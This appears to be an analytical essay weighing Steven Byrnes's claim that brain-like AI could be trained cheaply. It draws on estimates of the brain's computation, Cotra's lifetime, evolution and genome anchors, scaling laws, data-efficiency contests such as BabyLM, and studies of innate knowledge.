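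Byrnes expects the factor to be well below 1 once programmers have had a few years to write the algorithm directly for a chip. For example, one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a rhythm by sending a wave of activity repeatedly around a loop, though nobody can yet write equivalent code for a piece of cortex.

Cotra had two more reasons for giving the lifetime anchor so little weight. From how neural networks scale, she thought the anchor could be right only if the model ran on about 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP per second of experience, far less than a brain, and could learn from tasks that give feedback within about ten seconds. She doubted both conditions, especially the first. Byrnes replies that a different algorithm need not scale the same way.

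She also pointed out that if the anchor were right, someone could probably have built transformative AI already. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019, which many companies could afford, yet none had built it. Byrnes answers that they couldn't have done so without the right algorithm, which nobody has found yet.

That answer is fair, but it also shows how little we can conclude from lifetime compute alone. If the estimate of the brain's speed is sound, a growing child shows that about 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for one learner with one particular algorithm. It does not show whether engineers can find that algorithm or another as good. The much larger training runs since 2022 have not settled that question either, because they fit equally well with Byrnes's view that the right algorithm is missing and with the view that the brain starts life with a great deal already learned.

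Cotra's version of the anchor is easier to test, because GPT-6 Astra's training compute is within about 10% of her median estimate. If she chose the right factor, transformative AI should appear at roughly the scale of today's largest training runs. But her estimate spans a wide range, with half of its probability above 10²⁷, so a few more years without transformative AI would not refute it.

### Training with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute

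*Foom & Doom 1* predicts that brain-like AI would need a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. That is a fifth of a lifetime's computation at the low value and a fiftieth at the middle value. So the AI would have to learn more efficiently than the brain, using less computation than a child does, even on Byrnes's own figure for the brain.

The version with one gaming card requires even more. An RTX 4090 running for 30 years does about 8 × 10²² FLOP, close to the low estimate for a lifetime. But Byrnes expects training to take a couple of weeks, which would need about 800 cards without further savings.

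In a footnote, Byrnes assumes that an AI could grow up more than 100 times faster than a person, because it would process information faster and more in parallel and would waste less time than a human child does.

Faster and more parallel processing shortens training time but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it helps a researcher with many chips but not someone whose only chip is already running at full capacity. For one chip to be enough, the AI has to learn from less experience or do less computation per second of experience.

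For each version of the claim, the next table shows how many times smaller the allowed computation is than that of a 30-year lifetime. The table assumes that the chips run at full speed, so in practice the savings would have to be bigger.

| Version of the claim | FLOP available | Saving needed (low value) | Saving needed (middle value) | Saving needed (high value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | 5 | 50 | 5,000 |
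| Ten H100s for two weeks | 1.2 × 10²² | 8 | 80 | 8,000 |
| One RTX 4090 for a year | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 40 | 400 | 40,000 |

Cutting out wasted time might shorten the learning period by a factor of three. Byrnes notes in the 2021 essay that the cleverest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and they certainly didn't spend every minute learning efficiently. Fifteen years of waking hours are about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, a third of the 10⁹ used above.

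The rest would have to come from the factor of 100 that Byrnes allows for writing the brain's algorithm directly for a chip. Together the two savings would come to a factor of 300, which is more than enough for all three versions at the low value. At the middle value, it is enough for the first two and nearly enough for the gaming card. At the high value, all three fall short by a factor of more than 15. The claim about training therefore depends heavily on the unsupported factor of 100, unless the brain's speed is at or below the low value.

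Early versions of the algorithm may also be far from this efficient. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the first systems to match top human experts might need 1,000 times a human lifetime's compute. At the middle value, that is 10²⁷ FLOP, the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run. Byrnes expects researchers to improve the algorithm before then, because nobody would wait a year for a run to finish if a few months of programming could shorten it.

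### Fitting a childhood into weeks

Even with enough chips, a learner might not be able to go through 30 years of experience in two weeks. Byrnes's 2021 essay uses AlphaStar as a guide. AlphaStar's training run used 10²³ FLOP over 14 days, so the same hardware would take 140 days to do 10²⁴. Fitting 30 years of experience into 140 days means going through about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time.

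The chips would also have to exchange signals quickly. By one measure, the supercomputers of 2015 could not pass messages fast enough to simulate a brain even at normal speed. Byrnes thinks this measure is too pessimistic because it treats every connection as a link between distant chips. If 400 chips divided a brain between them, each would simulate a cube about 13.5 millimetres across, and most of the brain's connections are shorter than that. Byrnes calculates that the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the measure implies, but warns readers not to put much trust in the calculation.

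An AI's experience is harder to speed up than its computation. An AI running 800 times faster than a person could read books and watch videos at that pace, but not hold a conversation with a person or practise with a robot arm. Byrnes expects recorded material and virtual environments to be enough, with a little real-world practice at the end. An AI might also go through many experiences in parallel, as today's models do when they train on thousands of examples at once. People can't do that, so the brain provides no evidence about how well parallel learning would work with a brain-like algorithm.

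The total compute also depends on how many full-length runs a team needs. Byrnes thinks one or two might be enough after many smaller trials, because as far as Byrnes knows, OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once. Ten runs would use ten lifetimes of compute, which is still less than GPT-4 took unless the brain's speed is near the high value.

### Training once, running for a year

A brain does about as much computation when it is learning as when it is working, so training a person takes only about 20 times as much computation as a year of that person's work. For AI, Karnofsky puts this ratio at "several hundred million".

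The two figures imply very different training runs. A mind that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. If training it takes 20 times that much, the total would be 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice what was used to train GPT-3. If training takes 300 million times as much, the total would be 10³¹ FLOP, about ten thousand times what was used to train GPT-6 Astra.

A language model's ratio follows from the rules of thumb given earlier. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running takes two. The number of parameters cancels out, which leaves

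ratio = 3 × tokens used in training ÷ tokens processed in a year of running.

If one token corresponds to 0.3 seconds of thought, a year of thinking is about 10⁸ tokens. GPT-3 learned from 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, so its ratio is roughly 9,000, far above a person's and far below Karnofsky's figure.

Scaling laws, which describe how performance depends on a model's size and data, can produce a ratio in the hundreds of millions. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on the Chinchilla model found that a fixed amount of compute is best spent training on about 20 tokens per parameter. If we count each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as a parameter and each thought as a token, the brain ought to learn from 2 × 10¹⁵ thoughts, which would take about 20 million years. The ratio would be about 60 million, or 600 million with 10¹⁵ synapses.

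Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI and its economics, has argued that this is why people look so different from AI models. Byrnes summarises the argument in an update to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*: a brain of this size would benefit from millions of years of learning, but early humans would have died long before then. If Shulman is right, brains are badly undertrained for their size. Human-level AI would not be expensive to train as a result, since 20 years of learning is evidently enough for a person, but a developer who could afford a longer run would get a much more capable mind.

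Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. People who practise a skill often reach a plateau, which would be odd if their brains needed millions more years of learning to reach their potential, though ageing makes this evidence hard to interpret. Byrnes also thinks the brain's memory is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests. If it holds 100 gigabytes, at one byte per parameter, the ideal education shrinks from 20 million years to about 20,000. That is still a thousand times longer than a childhood, so a smaller memory cannot account for the whole difference.

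Byrnes favors the explanation that the cortex learns differently from a transformer, so Chinchilla's rule probably doesn't apply to it. The difference would have to be in how much data each needs, because model size cancels out of the formula above. A language model could get down to a person's ratio only by learning from much less data.

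## Do people learn from far less data than language models?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that leading AI models learn from close to a million times as much language as a person does. In the June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. If they are awake for 16 hours a day until they turn 18, they take in

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 2 × 10⁸ words,

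or about 200 million. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times Patel's figure for a person, and a ratio of a million takes 200 trillion. (A token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the true ratios are slightly lower.) Many companies keep their totals secret, but a LessWrong essay that disputes Byrnes's conclusions puts the largest training set of a leading open model at 40 trillion tokens, which gives a ratio of 200,000.

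People vary a lot in how much language they hear and read. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank says that some children hear a million words a month and others only 100,000. By the age of 20, someone who hears little and never reads has had about 30 million words, and a keen reader perhaps 400 million. A language model trained on 40 trillion tokens gets about 1.3 million times as much as the first person and 100,000 times as much as the second. Frank points out that even the children who hear the least can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

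### Driving and robots

Patel also compares how people and machines learn to drive. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel writes that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's previous 16 years of life.

That looks right for Tesla but is less clear for Waymo. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as many. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are only about 70 times as many hours, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Miles driven are only a rough measure of training data.

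Self-driving cars need more driving data than people partly because their onboard computers are small. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for roughly 32 billion parameters, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same performance. A critic of Byrnes on LessWrong gives a 60% chance that a much larger model, with over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

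Replying to the critic, Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a few dozen hours of driving lessons with a whole fleet's mileage. Byrnes argues instead that no known algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours even after the equivalent of a human childhood, 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. If one could, Byrnes thinks somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The critic concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are missing but doubts that an algorithm that included them would be easy or cheap to run.

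There is a similar gap in robotics. People can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, so the hardware can already do useful work. Yet Patel notes that AI trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still cannot do complex, open-ended tasks with the same machines.

### Do the senses make up the difference?

Counting words leaves out nearly everything a child sees, hears and touches. The LessWrong critic estimates that each of the million or so fibres in an optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second. At that rate, allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, a child receives about 300 terabytes of visual data by age 12. The model's forty trillion training tokens take up about 80 terabytes, or 20 if we count only the text's estimated information content. By these estimates, the child gets 4 to 15 times as much data as the model.

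Patel converts a childhood of sensory experience into tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would mean the model has taken in hundreds or thousands of times more data than a child. The two estimates differ so much because nobody knows how much visual input is useful, since most of what a person sees is the same as what they saw a moment earlier.

Patel and Byrnes answer that people born blind are generally as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. If so, a child can lose nearly all of that data and still develop normal intelligence, so the volume of data cannot matter much. But the critic guesses that the other senses together might supply as much as vision does. A blind child would then lose only half the data, and the argument would be much weaker. Byrnes also mentions deafblind people,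 who lose more. Patel points out that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

Touch and movement may still teach a blind child a great deal about objects, so the senses could explain some of the gap, though they seem unlikely to explain all of it. A fair comparison would also have to count the images that models train on.

### Skills learned from a prompt

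The critic's broader complaint is that these comparisons set a person who already understands the world against a network that starts from random numbers. A trained language model can often learn a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the documentation once. It does this from the text in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. A teenager's driving lessons are arguably more like this than like the model's original training.

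Patel replies that even trained models need a lot of data to acquire a lasting skill. AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rules, while an educated person can learn another programming language with far fewer teachers. During reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes, it may attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would try it once or twice.

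So the prompt comparison helps the models most with things that a few pages can explain. The ability to learn from a prompt also takes a lot of data to acquire. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the necessary internal circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least twelve times as much language as Patel's young adult has had.

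Another objection is that models learn much more than any person does. Their training data covers contract law, organic chemistry and obscure programming libraries, and they predict the next word of a text better than people can. Dividing by 100 to allow for this breadth, in line with Byrnes's guess about GPT-3's general knowledge, would reduce a ratio of 200,000 to 2,000. This adjustment is crude because nobody knows how much of the data goes towards breadth and how much towards basic competence. A better test is to give a model only as much text as a child gets.

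Until recently, few people had much reason to make models learn from less data. Frank wrote in 2023 that it had not been a priority, since the field was getting good results from scale. In games, a system can get extra practice just by using more computation. AlphaStar trained on about 18 years of human StarCraft games and then on roughly 13,300 years of games against itself.

Systems designed to learn from little experience have done far better. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that plans with a learned model of the game, beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It did very poorly at some games that require long exploration, scoring 100 on *Private Eye*, where the human score is about 70,000.

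### How much data could a bigger model save?

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, so perhaps today's models are simply too small. The scaling law from the Chinchilla project gives a way to check. It describes a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little data.

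Training compute is proportional to N × D. At the best split between the two, moving a little compute from data to parameters leaves the loss unchanged, which happens when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The parameter penalty is then β/α times the data penalty. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The parameter penalty vanishes, so the data penalty can grow to 1 + β/α times its old size without making the loss any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that this allows,

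D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

The answer depends on the exponents, which researchers have revised. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original Chinchilla project's fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the published numbers. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) gives another set of exponents for the same data.

| Source of the exponents | α | β | Data saved by unlimited parameters |
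|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla paper | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.35 | 0.46 | 6 times |

Patel rounds the saving to a factor of about 10. A factor of 7 would still leave a gap of 7,000 to 140,000 times, down from 50,000 to a million. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

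The calculation starts from a model with the best split between parameters and data, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. Patel's guess that leading models have around 5 trillion parameters matches that ratio if they train on 100 trillion tokens. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers now train small models on as many as 2,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Such a model has much more to gain from extra parameters. With the exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues, an infinitely large model could match its performance with about 160 times less data, which is still well short of the gap between people and language models.

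It also assumes that a formula fitted to finite models trained in the ordinary way still holds for infinitely large ones. Improved training methods could do better than the formula predicts, and a different kind of learning algorithm might not follow it at all.

### Training on a childhood's worth of text

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could do with 200 million tokens and as much computation as it could use. That number of tokens happens to be close to Patel's figure for a childhood.

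The standard approach soon stopped working because models that were too large, or that read the text too many times, began to memorise it instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers fixed this by raising weight decay, a steady pull on the parameters towards zero that discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard approach would have done with 3.75 times as much data. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of unlimited size raised that estimate to 5.17 times.

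They also tested the method on mathematics, starting from a Llama model that had finished its general training. The combined predictions of eight copies, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three tests. A single copy trained on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

The start-up Q Labs runs Slowrun, a public challenge to learn as much as possible from 100 million tokens. For this challenge, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained models of 1.8 billion parameters, saving a copy after every two passes through the text. Each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before, and the final system combined many copies, giving more weight to those that corrected the others' mistakes. After 960 passes in total, the system did as well as the challenge's baseline method would with 12.9 times as much text. It still got about half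 of a set of easy school science questions wrong.

In October, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, reported another gain for models trained on 100 million tokens. Their training recipe kept improving results as compute increased, whereas more compute could make a model worse under earlier recipes. It also reduced perplexity, roughly the number of likely candidates for the next word, by 14%.

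BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, sets stricter limits. Entrants in its main track may use 100 million words, about what a 12-year-old has heard, and those in a smaller track may use 10 million. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited training to ten passes through the text. More passes had raised scores the year before, which favoured teams with more computers, and no child hears the same sentences hundreds of times.

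Charpentier and colleagues report that, in the 2025 results, some models came close to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a test of grammar but fell short of people on broader tests of understanding. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat the organisers' best baseline, which they had built from the previous year's winning design. In a study presented at the same workshop, models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation.

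The 2026 contest kept the same word limits and added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). On 8 September the top public entry in the 10-million-word track came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carries out its own research. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, report that it averaged 42.25 across nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. Ten leading entries scored 67% to 73% on choosing the grammatical sentence out of two, but 36% to 41% on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing would give 37.5%.

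Ten million words is very little, since a child in a talkative household hears that many in ten months. But the contest's main track gives models as many words as a 12-year-old has encountered, and they still score below humans on the broader tests of understanding and below children on the rules of conversation. The breadth of what larger models know cannot explain this shortfall. The models' lack of sensory experience might explain some of it, although adding pictures has not helped so far. The one team that entered the contest's text-and-image track in 2025 scored below the baselines.

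### Paying for data with computation

Most of these methods save data by using more computation. The largest run in *q0* made 960 passes through 100 million tokens, so it processed 96 billion tokens. A model of the same size that read 12.9 times as much fresh text once would process 1.3 billion. Reducing the data by a factor of 13 therefore took about 75 times as much computation. The returns also diminished quickly, since 256 passes had already reduced the data needed by a factor of about 12. The combined system also needs more computation to run, because every copy in it has to process each prompt.

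The five-model system from Kim and colleagues also needed far more computation to train. If each model made 16 passes, as their rule of thumb suggests, training took 80 times as much computation as one pass with one model. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) deliberately used more computation by running text through the same layer of a network 16 times. This adds no parameters that could memorise the text. With about 10 million words, it raised the average score on three tests from 45.1 to 46.2.

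Some ways of saving data take little or no extra computation. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites the finding that a model can be trained on the same text up to four times with almost as much benefit as from fresh text, so those repeats take no more computation than new data would. A few methods save both data and computation. In one experiment that the LessWrong critic describes, a language model learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster after researchers first trained it on patterns generated by simple artificial rules. The critic expects savings like this to become rarer as researchers use up the easy ones.

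Byrnes objects that repeated passes have little to do with the comparison between people and machines. Even if AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, had needed only 100 of its 40 million practice games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. Counting every pass, *q0* used 96 billion tokens, almost 500 times a childhood's worth of language. This seems the right way to count for estimating compute, because every pass takes computation.

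Training compute is the amount of data multiplied by the computation used on each piece of it. A model that learns from 10¹⁴ tokens with 10²⁷ FLOP uses 10¹³ FLOP per token. A person who takes in 200 million words and whose lifetime compute is 10²⁴ FLOP, the middle value, uses 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word, although much of that computation goes on seeing and moving rather than on language. The person uses 500,000 times less language than the model but 500 times more computation per word, and so 1,000 times less compute in total. That total advantage falls to 10 with the high value for the brain's speed and rises to 10,000 with the low value, while the data gap stays the same.

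The critic infers that training general AI will probably take at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming card can supply. This goes further than the evidence, because all the methods described above build on today's neural networks, and an undiscovered algorithm might not need as much computation. Byrnes says the data gap is not the main basis for the low compute estimate.

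## Did evolution already pay for the brain's efficiency?

A language model starts training from random numbers, while a baby's brain already has a structure that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, suggests that babies may start with some grasp of what faces look like, how languages are built and how objects behave. If so, part of the learning happened during evolution, and counting only the computation in one lifetime underestimates how much is needed to produce a mind.

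### The evolution anchor

Alongside the lifetime anchor, Cotra calculated an evolution anchor, which adds up the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Those appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumes that the average ancestor over that time was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment. This gives

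10¹⁶ s × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

That is as much computation as 10¹⁷ human lifetimes, using the middle value for the brain's speed, and about 100 trillion times the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach that amount in another 20 years. Cotra gave this anchor 10% of the weight in her forecast and estimated about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need even more.

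Cotra had good reasons to think the figure was too high. Animal populations grew as large as their surroundings allowed, which was probably far larger than the search needed. Luck also strongly affected which animals left offspring, so each life was a noisy test of the animal's brain. Engineers could use smaller populations and cleaner tests. Cotra also points out that AlphaStar's training run equals less than a second of evolution, so it should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. GPT-6 Astra's run equals about a minute and a half. This comparison makes the machines look somewhat better than they should, because AlphaStar learned from human games and language models learn from human writing, all of which came from evolved brains.

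The figure could also be too low. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the main criticisms, including that rerunning evolution would require simulating the animals' surroundings as well as their brains. Nuño Sempere's estimates of the computation this would add range from 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to at least 4 × 10²⁹, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹, but simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10⁶⁰. In the discussion under *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, one commenter replies that AI developers will never get anywhere near the evolution anchor anyway.

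Another criticism is that we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that almost never happens. Allowing for this could multiply the estimate by up to a million, to 10⁴⁷.

Ahuja and Schmidt started instead from the energy the Earth has received from the sun. Converting it into computation at the human body's efficiency gives 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which they treat as an upper bound. This is close to Cotra's figure, but they warn that some inputs to her estimate are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

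Cotra's forecast, which combined all her anchors, has turned out too cautious. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), its central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. This is a reason to give the highest anchors less weight, although other parts of the forecast may also have contributed to the error.

### What fits in a genome

The usual reply to the evolution objection is that a genome is too small to hold a trained brain. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs. Each has four possible values and so takes two bits to record, which means the whole genome holds 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

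In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador compares this with the brain's wiring. He calculates that picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing where 10¹⁴ connections lead would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than 600,000 times what the genome can hold. That list would leave out how strong each connection is, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

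Dwarkesh Patel makes the same argument about AI models in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. The parameters of the largest models take up terabytes, far more than a genome could store. (Patel puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, apparently by counting a full byte for each base pair, but the conclusion is the same.) Patel thinks evolution's contribution was closer to the choices engineers make before training, such as the settings of the learning algorithm and the formula that scores its errors.

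On this view, a baby inherits an architecture, some learning rules and some reward signals, and has to learn nearly everything else. That seems right for most of what adults know, such as how to speak French. But the argument is weaker if the brain stores much less than its wiring suggests. Byrnes's estimate of about 100 gigabytes is only 130 times the size of the genome. The genome could then hold almost 1% of what an adult knows, which would be a lot of innate knowledge. So the low memory estimate that supports Byrnes's case for cheap hardware also makes it harder to dismiss evolution's contribution.

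A small genome may also have taken a very long search to find, since its length is a poor guide to how long that search took. A 128-bit encryption key fits in 16 bytes, yet guessing it could take 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. Evolution had an easier job than a codebreaker because it could build on slight improvements to the brain, while a nearly correct key is worthless.

Cotra's genome anchor tries to put a number on a search of this kind. It assumes that a developer has to find 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the genome, and that testing a candidate takes years of simulated experience, because the aim is to find something that learns well over a lifetime. With a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, an average test of five years and one test per parameter, the total is about

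10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10⁸ s × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10³³ FLOP.

This estimate is a hundred-millionth of the evolution anchor but still about a million times GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Cotra was sceptical of it. By the reasoning behind the estimate, a mouse-sized model that could pick up a new video game within an hour should have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020, and nobody had managed to make one.

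### How much can compact rules build?

Zador accepts that the genome is small but argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still grew up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Better learning algorithms can hardly explain abilities that appear before an animal has had time to learn.

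The genome can produce such abilities because it contains rules for wiring a brain, which take far less space than a list of connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Natural selection also favours animals that are competent early. If one species has 98% of its adult ability at birth and another has 50% and needs a month to catch up, the first will outcompete the second, other things being equal. Learning is worth the delay when conditions change too fast for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local ones are.

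Often an animal inherits a framework and fills it in by learning. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps seems innate, though each map is learned. Zador suspects that children learn language in a similar way. He concludes that training an artificial network takes the place of both evolution and learning, and that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as supervised learning.

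However, his best examples are walking, hunting and digging, and he notes that humans spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. The argument about AI that needs little computing power mostly concerns abilities like science and engineering, which evolution had no opportunity to build in directly.

Zador and his colleagues later tested how much ability can pass through a small genome (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They started with a network of about 600,000 connections that recognises handwritten digits. They then trained a second network, which had only about 2,000 parameters and played the part of the genome, to work out the strength of each connection from labels on the two neurons it joins. The resulting large network got 94% of digits right before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network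 and 10% for guessing. With about a thousandfold compression, it still got 79%.

So a compact set of rules can encode a lot of skill, at least for an easy task. But the brain's wiring would need about 2,000 times as much compression as the version that scored 94%.

The inherited skill did not make the networks learn faster. In a harder test with colour photographs, a network that started from the compressed rules began ahead of one that started from random numbers, but then improved at the same rate. Rules for recognising digits slightly slowed a network learning to recognise clothes. Passing on only the early layers of the photograph network did help another network learn to read house numbers. These results fit Zador's account of innate behaviour better than they explain why people learn new things so quickly, which is the ability that matters for brain-like AI.

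Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, propose that real genomes work in a similar way. They compare the genome to a generative model, a network that can turn a short list of numbers into a complete picture. In their analogy, the growing embryo unpacks the genome. Their theory describes how the compression might work, but doesn't establish how much knowledge the genome contains.

### What players already know

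Researchers can use video games to measure how much people rely on prior knowledge. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues made a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. They changed how the game looked, and in one version how its ladders worked, but kept the same layout and goal. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the rules.

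| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 |
| Background disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks, with decoys hiding where the objects are | 7.7 |
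| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, up from about three, and moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, which suggests the 20-minute average understates the difficulty.

The game was too large for a learning program to finish, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with a program on a simpler game. People needed about 3,000 key presses when the game looked normal and 6,500 when it was disguised. The program needed about 4 million for either version. The disguise cut the human advantage from about 1,300 times to 600. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold in this game, as it did in the larger one, they would still need over 100 times fewer key presses than the program.

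Some of that remaining lead may also come from prior knowledge. Even in the hardest version in the table, players could rely on things falling down and on the left arrow moving them left. The experiment can't separate knowledge that came from evolution from knowledge learned in childhood. A tendency to pay attention to distinct objects might be innate, but people have to learn that keys open doors.

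Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, giving a program called EMPA some of the knowledge that people have. EMPA starts with the ideas that the world contains objects and agents, that contact between them makes things happen, and that games have goals. It considers many possible sets of rules for a new game and favours those that best explain what it has seen. To learn more, it bumps into kinds of objects it has not touched yet. It then plans its moves by simulating the game under the most likely rules.

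The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, measuring efficiency by how many levels a player won and how few steps that took. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and better than theirs on about two-thirds. A standard deep-learning program that started without this knowledge was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

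EMPA had advantages that a person or a robot would not get. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to interpret images. It also described the rules in the same language the games' designers had used to write them. With ten kinds of objects, that language allows at least 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games, but picking out one of them takes only about 125 bits. EMPA's success also depended on how it explored, since it failed badly at many games when the researchers made it explore at random.

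Tsividis and colleagues attribute the knowledge people bring to a game to "evolution, development and culture", so their results do not show how much of it is innate. But a few researchers were able to write a useful version of that knowledge by hand, without rerunning any of evolution's search. Nobody has yet done the same for the real world, which is far more complicated than these games.

### Paying for the search again

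Evolution's total computation covers both finding a good design for a learner and training learners of that design, which an AI developer would do separately. The search that produced humans may have taken 10⁴¹ FLOP, but each child since then has learned with about 10²⁴ FLOP. A design for brain-like AI could likewise be extremely hard to find but take little computation to train. If the design relied on innate knowledge that nobody can write down, an AI would have to learn it during training, which would take more computation.

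Byrnes thinks developers will not have to repeat evolution's search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the genome to the code that programmers write for a learning algorithm, and a lifetime of learning to the training run. In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution. The Wright brothers likewise borrowed ideas from soaring birds without repeating the evolution of flight.

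Byrnes also argues that automated search is the wrong way to find learning algorithms. It works best for programs that need little computing power but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms need a lot of computing power, so testing millions of them would take far more, and Byrnes believes they rest on a few simple principles that people can work out. He says people designed every well-known learning algorithm, with the partial exception of GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt, which it acquired during training. He doubts that this kind of learning is enough for general AI. But the exception matters more now that models can learn so much from a prompt, because an automated search produced that ability.

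Byrnes argues that even if the algorithm is simple, evolution would have taken a long time to produce a technological civilisation, because the algorithm also needs a big enough brain, suitable rewards and a culture full of ideas to learn from. Early humans had little reason to share ideas without listeners, or to listen before others were sharing. An AI would have all of human culture available from the start.

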